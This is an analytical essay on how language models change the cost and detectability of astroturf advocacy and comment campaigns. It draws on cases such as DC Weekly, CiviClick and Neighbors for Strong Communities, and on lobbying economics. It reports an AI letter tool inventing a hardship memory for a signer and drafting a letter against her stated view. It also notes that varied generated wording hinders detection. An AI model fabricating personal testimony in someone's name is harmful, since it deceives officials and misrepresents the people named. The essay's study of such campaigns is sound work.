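Nobody seems to have measured how much a model saves on planning an advocacy campaign. Much of consultants' early work is research and drafting, such as reading the proposed rule, listing the officials who matter and writing talking points. Models do this work well, if not always reliably. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, compared with 17.9 percent for the previous version. The consultant's other assets are harder to replace. For example, a model can list a county's civic groups but has no standing with the people who run them.

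The best field evidence comes from propaganda. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators copied stories from other sites word for word until September 2023, when they began having an OpenAI model rewrite stories with a chosen slant. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Copying had required no writing, so cheaper writing cannot fully explain the increase. Notes the model left in some articles show that the operators also used it for planning, by having it score incoming stories for importance, presumably to decide which to use. The site then drew on a wider range of sources and topics, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old. The researchers could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

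Delivering messages was already cheap for anyone with an advocacy platform or a script, but a script works only on the web form it was written for. An AI agent, a model that operates software by itself, can read an unfamiliar form and fill it in. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 percent on the part of OSWorld 2.1 that Anthropic ran, a benchmark that tests models on ordinary computer tasks.

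Agents are an expensive way to submit letters in bulk. If an agent read 50,000 tokens of web page and wrote 1,000 for each submission, it would cost about 11 cents per letter at GPT-6 Sol's prices, or $2,200 for 20,000 letters. That is more than thirty times the cost of writing the letters with Sol, and a script would submit them for almost nothing. An agent is the better choice for sending forty letters to a town council whose form no platform supports, because the whole job costs less than $5 and needs no programmer.

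Small campaigns therefore gain more than the price of text alone would suggest, because fixed costs make up most of their budget, and a model lowers those costs by drafting the plan, building the website and working out the council's form. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a paper on how language models persuade, similarly mentions in passing that lower costs put large-scale persuasion within reach of small political groups and commercial interests. A property developer who wanted sixty distinct letters to a planning board would once have needed a consultant on a monthly retainer of $5,000 or more. The developer still has to find sixty residents or take the risk of inventing them.

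### Checking the letters and the signers

Musser's formula assumes that someone reads every draft, and at 2026 prices the reading costs far more than the writing. For 20,000 letters, one person reading a letter a minute at $25 an hour would take 333 hours and cost about $8,300, compared with $3.30 to $330 for generating the text. A sponsor will be tempted to skip the reading. Checking a sample of 400 letters costs less than $170 and will catch a fault that affects the whole batch, such as a wrong docket number. It will miss most one-off errors, such as a letter in which the model invented an asthmatic child for the signer.

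Only the signers can catch that kind of error, and asking them also settles whether they agreed. Texting all 20,000 to confirm would cost about $1,000 at RumbleUp's rates. A two-minute call from a voice model to each signer would cost about $2,000 plus model usage, if they all answered. A sponsor can therefore find out whether its signers are real for a few percent of what it spent on finding them.

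Cost did not prevent checking in the net neutrality case, though, where a few dozen phone calls would have been enough. Cheaper checking helps sponsors who want an honest campaign and gives those who prefer not to know less of an excuse.

### The risk of exposure

A sponsor's expected cost of exposure is what it stands to lose in fines, bad publicity and a failed campaign, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A model lowers that chance by giving each letter its own wording. Before DC Weekly switched to using a model, anyone could paste a sentence from one of its stories into a search engine and find the original. After the switch, such searches returned nothing. Wack and colleagues could still match many stories to their sources, because the facts, quotations, and photographs or videos were the same and the stories had appeared on the same day. Letters written from one set of talking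 points should similarly share arguments, but shared arguments are weaker evidence than shared sentences, because honest campaigns share arguments too.

The model's output also exposed DC Weekly. Some articles went online with the model's notes to the operators still attached. One began, "Please note: The tone of the article is critical of the US position". A human writer would be unlikely to leave that in, but an operator who publishes thousands of texts without reading them will sooner or later publish one like it.

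Using stolen names is as risky as it was before language models, and the risk grows with the size of the campaign. If one person in a thousand discovers a letter in their name and complains, a campaign with 20,000 stolen names faces twenty complaints. Varying the wording does not reduce that number. It may make each complaint more damaging, because when a letter describes the signer's family or job, it is harder to claim that they approved it with a click and forgot.

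Developers have started to add their own traces to generated text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that future Claude models will use a secret key to choose between equally good words, so that anyone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote a passage. Anthropic is doing this to comply with European Union law, and it and other large developers have signed the same code of practice. Anthropic says the watermark will apply worldwide, including when customers reach the supported models through other companies' cloud services.

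The watermark may prove little about a single advocacy letter. Detection works poorly on short passages, and a positive result would show only that Claude helped, which is true of many sincere letters. The mark also contains no information about the customer. A batch should be easier to judge, because faint evidence from thousands of letters adds up. If nearly every letter on one side of a docket carried the same developer's mark, and letters on the other side did not, an agency would have good reason to ask who had organised the marked letters.

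The developer may also hold records. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts to its Fable models and their responses for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A sponsor who orders 20,000 letters from such a model therefore leaves a copy of the order with a third party for at least a month. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave no such copy. This is one reason Musser found that monitoring by developers adds little to a propagandist's costs.

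## How have paid campaigns used language models so far?

The clearest evidence of a language model writing letters for an American advocacy campaign comes from one group, Neighbors for Strong Communities, which texted residents of Tennessee and California in the summer of 2026. A better-known campaign, which headlines treated as AI astroturf, sent more than 20,000 emails to Southern California's air-quality regulator in 2025 through a platform that advertises AI drafting. The platform's chief executive denies that AI wrote any of those emails, and nobody has shown that it did. Some of the people named on the emails say they never sent them, which was also the complaint in the 2017 net neutrality case.

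### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7-5 against two rules meant to shift the region from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have set manufacturers sales targets for electric models, rising from 30 percent in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold. The district estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, the board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules.

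Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the emails. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. This does not prove that Sempra paid for the campaign. Klink did not answer questions about who paid or how much, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation that uncovered the campaign. The campaign counts as astroturf as long as its sponsor stays hidden.

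Klink hired CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells software for contacting officials. Most of what is known about the work comes from Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview with Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger. It is best read as an advertisement. Clevinger said the company contacted more than half a million people from its own database and generated more than 20,000 messages. Klink said the company guaranteed its results. The campaign had two rounds because the district amended the rules halfway through and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. The second round produced three times as many emails as the first.

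On these figures, about 4 percent of the people contacted wrote in, or somewhat fewer if the audience was well over half a million. If the 20,000 covers both rounds, about 5,000 emails came from the first and 15,000 from the second. Some people could have written in both, so the number of separate people could be as low as 15,000, or 3 percent. Both rates are high compared with the 1.4 percent of people on an organisation's own mailing list who respond to an advocacy email. They are possible, though, because CiviClick used several channels and probably contacted some people more than once. CiviClick also advertises a database of 58 million "online activists", who may sign more readily than the general public.

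The guarantee is more worrying than the rate because, if real people are slow to respond, it gives the vendor the same reason to invent consents that the net neutrality lead generators had. There is no evidence that CiviClick invented any.

### What five replies can establish

The volume alone made the district's staff suspicious, because an agenda item usually gets only a handful of comments. They also found an email thanking the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that the district itself had drafted, and several messages under different names from a single CiviClick address. Both have innocent explanations. The email could be a template sent to the wrong list, and a platform that delivers mail for its users may send all of it from one address.

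The agency's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied, of whom two said they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Nichols's *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* accurately reports that a majority of respondents disowned their comments, but that majority was only three people.

If the five were a random sample of all the signers, three denials would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 95 percent for the share of emails that were unauthorised. In a batch of 20,000, that is 3,000 to 19,000 emails. If all 172 people had replied and split the same way, the interval would have narrowed to between 52 and 67 percent.

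The five people who replied were almost certainly not a random sample, since 97 percent of those contacted did not answer. People who find their names on an email they didn't send have more reason to reply than people who clicked a button and forgot about it, which would make the problem look worse than it was. Invented people can't reply, which would make it look better. Without any assumption about the 167 who didn't answer, the replies show only that between 3 and 170 of the 172 had not sent their emails.

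A Sierra Club campaigner also contacted people on the list and reached four, all of whom denied writing, according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), an article in Fast Company. Adding them gives seven denials out of nine and a range of 40 to 97 percent. However, the Sierra Club had supported the rules, and the same doubts about who answers apply. A denial also doesn't prove forgery, since people forget what they have clicked on. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Records of when and from which internet address each signer filled in a form could settle most of these questions.

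### What AI contributed

The headline on the Government Technology reprint describes the comments as AI-generated, but the reporters wrote that it was not clear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use AI tools in this campaign, though it offers them to clients. The company says its software normally asks a supporter questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their household budget, and tailors an email to the answers. It also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

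There are reasons to doubt the denial, but not enough evidence to count the emails as a case of machine-written advocacy. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger contrasted the campaign with standard form letters and boasted of "individual storytelling at a uniquely granular level". Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical". But software could vary letters long before language models, by filling in blanks and shuffling paragraphs. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspect but did not conclude that AI had written them.

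Even if a model wrote them, the writing would have cost far less than finding the signers. Clevinger called the outreach "grueling work" and credited Klink with raising enough money for it.

### Whether the emails decided the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The agency's spokeswoman could not comment on whether they had. Klink said CiviClick made "the ultimate difference", but Klink was a client speaking in a sponsored interview.

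The board had many other reasons to hesitate. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, warned members that his office would take legal action against any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents, although Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to object. About 250 people joined the board meeting, and many of the opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes.

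Clevinger said his side "won by one vote". The margin was two, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. Any of these pressures could have decided the outcome, and nothing published so far isolates the effect of the emails.

Some real signers may also have objected to something the district had not proposed, if the outreach messages described the rules as Klink did. Klink told the magazine that one of the rules covered air conditioners, but neither did. Klink also said that people basically would not have been able to buy a gas replacement, or would have paid a tax on it. Officials said the rules would not have stopped anyone from buying a gas appliance.

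### The Bay Area and North Carolina

In another campaign, board members of the Bay Area's air regulator received emails asking for studies of the economic effects of its rules. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) attributes the campaign to the Common Sense Coalition, a project of a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66. The coalition used Speak4, a platform that advertises AI features. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had not sent the emails in their names.

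The 12 percent figure (10 of 85) is a minimum, because it counts only the people who denied sending an email. Whatever the explanation, it is stronger evidence of a problem than the five replies in Los Angeles. But the evidence of AI use is no stronger. Nichols, a former chair of the state's Air Resources Board, had written that the coalition was "using AI", and the newspaper had to publish a correction because the coalition says its campaign did not use it.

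In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to a Sierra Club statement in CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Takemura found that nobody had opened a formal investigation by mid-March, and none has been publicly reported since.

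Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, describes between 1,000 and 1,500 emails that CiviClick delivered to the commissioners of Forsyth County in favour of a gas pipeline expansion by the Williams Companies. The emails were nearly identical, which is evidence against the use of a language model. Two commissioners wrote back to the listed senders, who said they had not sent anything. Some had never heard of the pipeline.

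The sponsor gave two accounts of how people had agreed. A company representative wrote that residents had completed the steps and sent the messages themselves. But Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that senders had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". That would mean they had agreed to the general subject rather than to a specific letter, which would explain why people did not recognise messages sent in their names.

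Clevinger told Soraghan that CiviClick "does not run campaigns for anyone" and compared it to an airline that isn't responsible for the in-flight film. In the sponsored interview a month earlier, Clevinger had said that CiviClick's staff contacted half a million Californians from the company's own database. Williams suggested that CiviClick could supply contact details for each sender, and Clevinger did not respond when Soraghan asked about it. The commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously for a resolution criticizing the pipeline. One of them, Dan Besse, said the emails had backfired but had not caused the result.

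### An opponent's letter in favour of a merger

There is much stronger evidence of AI writing by Neighbors for Strong Communities, because a critic saw its software in use. According to The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger*, the founders incorporated the group in Washington, D.C., in June 2026, and several of its directors had worked as political consultants. One director, Tanner Kelly, also founded Influent, the company whose AI drafts the group's letters.

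That summer Paramount Skydance was trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, and Bonta and 11 other state attorneys general had sued to block the purchase. Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, had reportedly threatened to move the studio out of California. In August the group texted Californians that the state could lose thousands of jobs and asked them to write to Bonta. Kelly would not name the group's donors but said the campaign operated independently of Paramount. Warner denied paying for the texts, and Paramount did not comment. Without the donors' names, outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a stake in the merger paid for the campaign.

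Rachel Antell, who researches and licenses archive footage for documentaries, opposed the merger. She tried the group's website on 20 August and wrote about it in The Contrarian, an American political newsletter. A form on the site asked visitors to describe a time when they, or someone close to them, had lost a job or struggled to make ends meet. Antell instead typed 14 words thanking Bonta for working to block the merger and save media jobs.

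Moments later a draft addressed to Bonta appeared in her email account, signed with her name and ZIP code and ready to send. It urged him to drop his opposition to the merger and included a memory she had never mentioned, of "a time when finding consistent work felt impossible". Most likely, the software had instructions to argue for the merger and include a personal story, and the model made one up when her answer contained none.

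Kelly calls the letters "AI-assisted" rather than AI-generated, says the software helps people tell their real stories, and points out that senders can review a draft before sending it. He wrote to Antell after her article appeared, and she reports in a follow-up for The Contrarian that he conceded she had uncovered something that "should not have happened". He said the group had strengthened its safeguards to stop the system from inventing or inferring personal details. He also objected that she had knowingly entered a contrary answer in an advocacy group's campaign to see what would happen, which she does not dispute. When she next tried the form, the group had closed it.

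The review step is a reasonable defence against the most striking part of Antell's experience, because almost anybody who opposed the merger would notice a letter supporting it. It protects much less against invented details in letters from people who agree with the group. A supporter who skims a draft and likes its conclusion may well leave in an invented sentence about hard times. Kelly promised a fix for that problem, but nobody outside the group has been able to test it.

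About a month after the texts, Common Dreams' *‘Massive Betrayal’* (2026) reported anger at a deal between Paramount and California's leaders over the merger. Ellison had reportedly given Bonta until 1 October to settle before the studio began to leave. That threat would have mattered far more than a batch of emails, so the deal is little evidence that they worked.

### Cameras in Knox County

The same group had already tried its method in Tennessee. The sheriff's office in Knox County used a network of Flock Safety cameras, which read the licence plates of passing cars, and many residents disliked it. In July 2026, Ashley Smith received a text from Neighbors for Strong Communities asking her to support the cameras. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the group offered AI help with an email to officials, and that Smith noticed she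 would get it only if she said she was in favour. *Knox County cancelled a Flock Safety contract* (Direct Message News, 2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting, says she had filled in the form twice, once in favour and once against.

Readers could learn little from the text about who was behind it. The group described on its website a partnership in which Flock contributed its experience of public safety technology, while Neighbors "independently designed and managed" the campaign. Neither organisation answered Sledge's questions. It is not known whether Flock paid for the campaign or had any business relationship with Influent.

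Larsen Jay, a county commissioner until August, gave The Intercept eight of the emails supporting Flock. No two were identical and several contained personal details, but he considered them "form letters". Another commissioner, Andy Fox, received dozens of emails that he regarded as templates. Two residents confirmed that they had sent theirs, although one had since changed her mind. Checking with the signers had exposed the net neutrality comments, but here it supported the campaign's claim that real people were writing.

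Accounts differ on how the emails were sent. Antell quotes a resident who said the site sent the message straight to the commission under the participant's name. When Antell tested the Paramount form herself, the software left a draft in her email account for her to send. The group may have changed the design between campaigns, or the resident may have misunderstood what happened. This matters because Kelly's defence depends on the signer having a chance to read the letter.

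The campaign failed, and better letters would probably not have saved it. The county commission voted in August to cancel the arrangement, which had already brought Flock more than $2 million. By then the group was arguing against most of the local establishment. The mayor, Glenn Jacobs, and a commissioner had publicly called for a halt to the cameras by 27 July, as WIVK's *Jacobs, Thompson Call for Knox County to Halt Flock Camera Deployment* (2026) reported. Jacobs announced before leaving office in August that he was cancelling the contract. Jay estimated the opposition he met in person at 99 to 1. Some commissioners also objected that nobody had asked them to approve a contract.

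Opponents also organised mail. The conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity ran a web page, *Tell Knox County Commissioners*, that invited residents to sign a letter against the cameras. Like the form Smith filled in, it offered text for only one side, though an advocacy group has no duty to write letters for its opponents. But Americans for Prosperity is a long-established organisation and put its own name on the appeal, while "Neighbors" was a few weeks old, came from Washington and sent its texts from local area codes.

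### Real signers, borrowed reasons

The lead generators of 2017 faked the signers' consent. The Influent letters have real signers, who have read at least a text message about the issue and, in the design that Antell tested, have to send the letter themselves. If anything in a letter is false, it is the reasoning or the experience. Antell likewise writes that the 2017 campaigns counterfeited people, while this one "recruits real people and invents their reasoning".

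People who sign form letters also use someone else's argument, but officials can usually tell because the same paragraph arrives hundreds of times. Generated letters can each be worded differently, which hides the shared source. They may also describe a personal experience, such as struggling to find work, which a form letter could not claim on behalf of thousands of strangers. A commissioner who reads such a claim will take it as the constituent's own testimony.

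This makes a charge of forgery harder to bring. A signer who is asked whether they sent the letter will say yes, and the organiser can add that the signer had the chance to correct it. To find a problem, an investigator would have to ask about individual sentences, and many signers would no longer remember which ones they wrote. Whether the law covers a false statement that a real signer has approved is a separate question. The delivery also gives investigators fewer clues, because emails sent from each participant's own account do not share a sending address, whereas several of those to the air district did.

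The evidence for this change is still thin, because it all comes from one group and one vendor over a few months. People in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and North Carolina still complained in 2025 and 2026 that campaigns had used names without permission, though nobody has established that those campaigns used AI to write the letters. So far, few disputes over consent involve proven machine writing. One possible reason is that a tailored letter is most useful to a sponsor who has found a real person to send it, since a template works just as well with a stolen name.

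Jay recognised the Knox County emails as a set even though they differed, so the software had not fully disguised their common origin. He had only eight to compare, and he already knew from conversation that few people he met supported the cameras. An official who receives such letters on an issue that divides the public would have less reason to be suspicious.

If Influent kept both people's answers and the letters, it should be able to tell how often its drafts departed from the answers. Antell asked the group to compare them and to email everyone who had taken part, advising them to check what went out in their names. When she published her follow-up, the group had posted nothing about the error on its website.

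## Do lower costs lead to more campaigns, and who gains?

Cheaper letters lead to more astroturf only if cost was holding sponsors back. Cost rarely stopped a large company with a lot at stake, but it may well have stopped a property developer facing a town planning board. Nobody counts astroturf campaigns, which only work if they go unnoticed, so the best evidence comes from the related markets of lobbying and election finance.

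### Why companies spend so little already

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns spent about $200 million that year, while donors could try to influence government decisions worth hundreds of billions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the puzzle remained three decades later. Defence firms and people connected with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government signed about $134 billion of defence contracts. By one estimate, $192,000 in contributions saved a sugar subsidy in 1985 that was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years.

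If returns like that were easy to get, companies would have spent heavily to get them. But 40 percent of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee, the fund through which a company's managers give to candidates, and only 4 percent of the committees' gifts came near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that campaign contributions buy much less influence than people think. In three out of four of the nearly 40 studies they reviewed on whether contributions change votes in Congress, the effect was either undetectable or in the wrong direction. In their own data on House votes from 1978 to 1994, contributions seemed to have a small effect, but it disappeared when they compared each member with the same member in other years. They think most donors give for roughly the reasons people give to charity. In 2000, some 21 million individuals gave an average of $115 each,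 and probably few of them expected a subsidy in return.

The figures predate the 2010 court rulings that let companies spend without limit on independent election advertising, but even a tenfold rise in spending would not close the gap. Contributions also differ from letters, since the law caps them and everyone can see who gave. Still, a company with a billion dollars at stake is unlikely to have been waiting for letters to get cheaper. If it held back, it probably doubted that letters would work or feared getting caught.

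### The cost of getting started

Price could still matter to organizations that have never run a campaign. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 publicly traded American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 percent of them lobbied the federal government in that time. A company that lobbied one year had a 92 percent chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96 percent of lobbying spending came from companies that had also lobbied the year before.

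Large companies with permanent interests would show some of this persistence anyway. To separate the two explanations, the economists modelled a company that must pay a one-off cost to find lobbyists, teach them the business and identify its allies. It then has a reason to keep lobbying through a quiet year, because stopping could mean paying again. In two of their estimates, after allowing for company size and other differences, having lobbied last year raised the chance of lobbying this year by 44 and 65 percentage points.

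A change in immigration law provided a cleaner test. In 2004 the annual cap on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 on a date Congress had set years earlier. In a group of 171 large, patent-heavy companies, the share lobbying on skilled immigration rose from 6 to 12 percent. Nearly all the newcomers to the issue already lobbied on something else. Companies that had not been lobbying stayed out, even when they depended heavily on the visas. The only exception in the full sample of 3,260 companies was Nike.

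Language models can lower part of that starting cost, such as the cost of researching allies and learning the rules, but they can't supply the trust that lobbyists build with officials over years. A letter campaign needs less of that trust than a meeting does, so it is a natural first step for a company with no Washington office. Cheaper campaigns may also lead existing sponsors to take on issues they used to let go. In the study, 60 percent of the companies that lobbied in consecutive years changed their list of issues, which suggests that moving to a new issue costs little for a company that already lobbies.

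### When a campaign is worth buying

A sponsor gains from a campaign if

ΔP × V > F + cN

where V is what winning is worth to the sponsor, ΔP is how much the campaign raises the chance of winning, F is the fixed cost, N is the number of letters and c is the cost of each one, including the cost of finding someone to sign it. A careful sponsor would also add the expected cost of exposure to the right-hand side. Dividing the total cost by V gives the smallest improvement in the odds that makes the campaign worthwhile.

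The table applies this to three disputes. The values at stake are invented. The costs of the first two campaigns are also invented, but they are based on the rates already given for consultants, writers and recruiting. Finding a signer costs $3 in the state campaign and $30 in the planning dispute, because there are few neighbours and somebody has to knock on doors. The third campaign is the broadband industry's, which actually cost $8.2 million.

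| Campaign | Value of winning | Cost before models | Cost with models | Gain in odds needed before | Gain needed now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 letters to a planning board | $200,000 | $17,175 | $2,800 | 8.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 2,000 letters to a state agency | $2 million | $68,500 | $46,000 | 3.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 8.5 million comments to a federal agency | $1 billion | $8.2 million | $8.2 million | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |

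The lower cost could easily change the developer's decision, since few people would bet that sixty letters improve the odds by 8.6 points, but 1.4 points sounds reasonable. Almost none of the saving comes from the letters, which cost $375 to write by hand. The other $14,000 comes from replacing three months of a consultant's retainer with the developer's own time using a model, assumed to cost $1,000. A developer saves much less if the chatbot's plan is no good, or if the board members know everyone in town and notice strangers.

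Cheaper writing changes nothing for the largest campaigns. The broadband companies were already paying almost nothing for writing, and they would have bought the campaign at several times the price if they believed it improved their odds of success by a few percentage points.

In the middle case, the old cost assumes 2,000 separately written letters. With the usual form letter, the campaign would have cost $56,000, so the model saves only $10,000, all of it on planning. But if officials take varied letters more seriously, the letters might raise the odds by three percentage points instead of one. The form-letter campaign would then be worth $20,000 to the sponsor and cost $56,000, while the campaign with the model would be worth $60,000 and cost $46,000. Under these assumptions, the model makes the campaign worthwhile mainly by varying the letters, which depends entirely on whether officials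 do respond to variety.

### A contest between two sides

The condition assumes that the sponsor faces no opposing campaign, but in a real dispute both sides may have the same tools. A standard economic model of this kind of fight is the Tullock contest, named after the same Gordon Tullock.

Say that two sides want a prize worth V and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of the letters. If one side sends x letters and the other sends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y). At a cost of c per letter, its expected profit is

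V × x/(x + y) − cx

One more letter raises its chance of winning by about y/(x + y)². It therefore keeps adding letters until the value of the next one has fallen to its cost:

V × y/(x + y)² = c

The other side faces the same calculation with x and y swapped, so both sides send the same number of letters. Setting y = x in the equation gives V/(4x) = c, so each side sends V/(4c) letters. Each letter costs c, so each side spends V/4.

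The amount each sponsor spends doesn't depend on the cost per letter. If the prize is $100,000 and a letter costs $10, each of the two sponsors sends 2,500 letters and spends $25,000. If the cost falls to 20 cents, each sends 125,000 letters, still spends $25,000 and still has an even chance of winning. The official receives 250,000 letters instead of 5,000. Both sponsors would be better off if neither sent anything and the official tossed a coin, but a sponsor that stopped alone would lose to the other.

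Language models also cut costs by far less than fifty-fold for anyone who uses real signers. If finding a person costs $3 and writing a letter by hand costs $6.25, making the writing free cuts the cost of a letter from $9.25 to $3, and the number of letters roughly triples. If both sides were already using form letters, the number does not change.

When only one side's cost per letter falls, that side wins more often and earns more. Each side still adds letters until the next one is worth what it costs. Dividing one side's equation by the other's shows that the cheaper side's share of the letters, and so its chance of winning, is its rival's cost per letter divided by the sum of the two costs. With costs of 20 cents and $10, the cheaper side sends about 9,600 letters against 190 and wins 98 percent of the time. Each side now spends only about $1,900, because the expensive side sends so few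 letters that the cheaper side has little reason to send more. The cheaper side's expected profit rises from $25,000 to about $96,000, while its rival's falls from $25,000 to less than $40.

An early adopter of language models could enjoy an advantage like this only for a while, since anyone can buy the same model at the same price. Sponsors who invent supporters can have a more lasting advantage over sponsors who recruit real ones. At 49 cents for a fake net neutrality comment and $3 for a real supporter, the formula gives the side using fakes 86 percent of the letters. This gap existed before language models, but they make it safer to exploit.

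### Where the contest model breaks down

The weakest assumption is that officials decide by counting letters. Agencies are not supposed to do that, and if they ignored the count entirely, sponsors would do best to send nothing. Even if officials only discount large numbers, each additional thousand letters gains sponsors less, so they send fewer than the formula predicts. Volume can also hurt the sender's case, as it did with the air-quality district's staff in Los Angeles.

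Campaigns can also run out of people to recruit. A county with 50,000 adults cannot provide 125,000 honest signers for each side, and the last few thousand signers will cost far more to find than the first few thousand. In a small place, the model's prediction can come true only if some signers are fake.

Under the formula, a side that sends one letter is also certain to win if the other sends none. Many disputes have only one organised side, for instance when a rule costs a single industry a great deal and saves each member of the public a few dollars. Agencies sometimes adopt such rules anyway, so a sponsor in that position gets much less for its money than the formula predicts.

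These problems still allow a modest conclusion. When both sides can get the same cheap letters, the main effect is more mail rather than a different winner, and the extra work falls on whoever has to read it.

### What consultants can still charge for

Cheaper writing may not hurt grassroots-for-hire firms much, because their clients were paying mostly for other things. A thousand handwritten letters at $6.25 each would make up less than 4 percent of the $175,000 that the median firm in Walker's survey earned from its biggest campaign.

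Research on Washington lobbyists gives some idea of what clients pay for. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) studied records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had given money to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked mainly on a few issues. Outside lobbying firms billed 8 to 10 percent more when someone on the team had a relevant connection, and 3 to 5 percent more when someone was a relevant specialist. The connection added $5,000 to $6,000 to an average report of $63,200.

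When a member of Congress moved to a new committee, lobbyists who had donated to that member were much more likely than others to start working on the committee's subjects. When an issue suddenly became important in Congress, generalists took up the extra work, and specialists in the issue did not earn more.

That last finding is the most relevant to language models, because it suggests that issue knowledge was already easy to supply before software could produce it. Expertise still had some value. Politicians dealt mostly with lobbyists from their own party, but the share from the other party was 17 percent among generalists and about 9 points higher among specialists, which makes sense if politicians wanted to learn from the specialists. Campaign donations are a crude measure of relationships, and federal lobbyists do a different job from firms that organise letters. Even so, both trades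 sell knowledge and access, and access seems harder to copy.

For a grassroots firm, access means knowing the pastor, the union local and the head of the chamber of commerce well enough that they return its calls. Firms should still be able to charge as much for those relationships and for a good list of likely supporters, but not for drafting. A consultant who billed 20 hours at $150 to $400 an hour for talking points and sample letters charged $3,000 to $8,000 for work that a client can now do in an afternoon with a language model and ask a lawyer to check.

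New entrants can't charge by the letter for text that costs a fraction of a cent, because competitors will give it away, so they charge for what remains scarce or difficult to provide. Some sell subscriptions, some bill per message, and some guarantee results. If recruiting a real supporter costs $2.81, a vendor that has promised 20,000 letters for a fixed fee keeps about $56,000 more by inventing the signers. A flat subscription doesn't create that incentive. Newcomers buying a small campaign from a company they have never used are the most exposed to this fraud.

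New business is also most likely to come from small campaigns. A vendor could do the sixty-letter planning job for a few thousand dollars and make a profit. This would barely affect the established consultancies, which rarely took on work that small.

### Paying a real organisation

A sponsor can also pay a group that officials already know, rather than working through the public. Big American companies give a great deal through charitable foundations, and Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, matched those gifts against nearly a million comments that organisations filed on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. In the year of a gift and the year after it, a nonprofit was 76 percent more likely than usual to comment on the same rule as its donor. The increase was 46 percent in the strictest test, which allowed for how active each company and each nonprofit was in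 each year. Both increases are from a low base, since only 0.175 percent of all possible pairs of company and nonprofit comment on the same rule in any year. In the strictest test, gifts made in the year after a comment had no such association, which counts against the innocent explanation that companies fund groups working on the same subjects anyway.

The wording of the nonprofit's comments also moved closer to the donor's, though by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The agencies' response was larger. When a nonprofit that had recently received a company's donation also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 0.16 standard deviations closer to the company's comment. Agencies that name commenters also cited the company about a third more often.

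The companies gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules, compared with the roughly $538 million they spent lobbying the same agencies. The $251 million includes every gift to those groups, and many must have had nothing to do with politics. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) used a different method and estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount two and a half times what the companies' political action committees gave.

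This pattern may arise because some groups change their position for money, or because companies find groups that already agree with them and pay for the time it takes to say so. Some cases look like the first. In 2014 Florida Power and Light doubled its donations to the Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, while pressing state regulators to restrict rooftop solar power. The conference filed comments copied from the utility's lobbying material. The regulators cited them and cut the state's energy-efficiency goals by 90 percent. In Ohio, metadata showed that a utility's lobbyist had created the files containing several local groups' testimony in favour of the utility's bailout.

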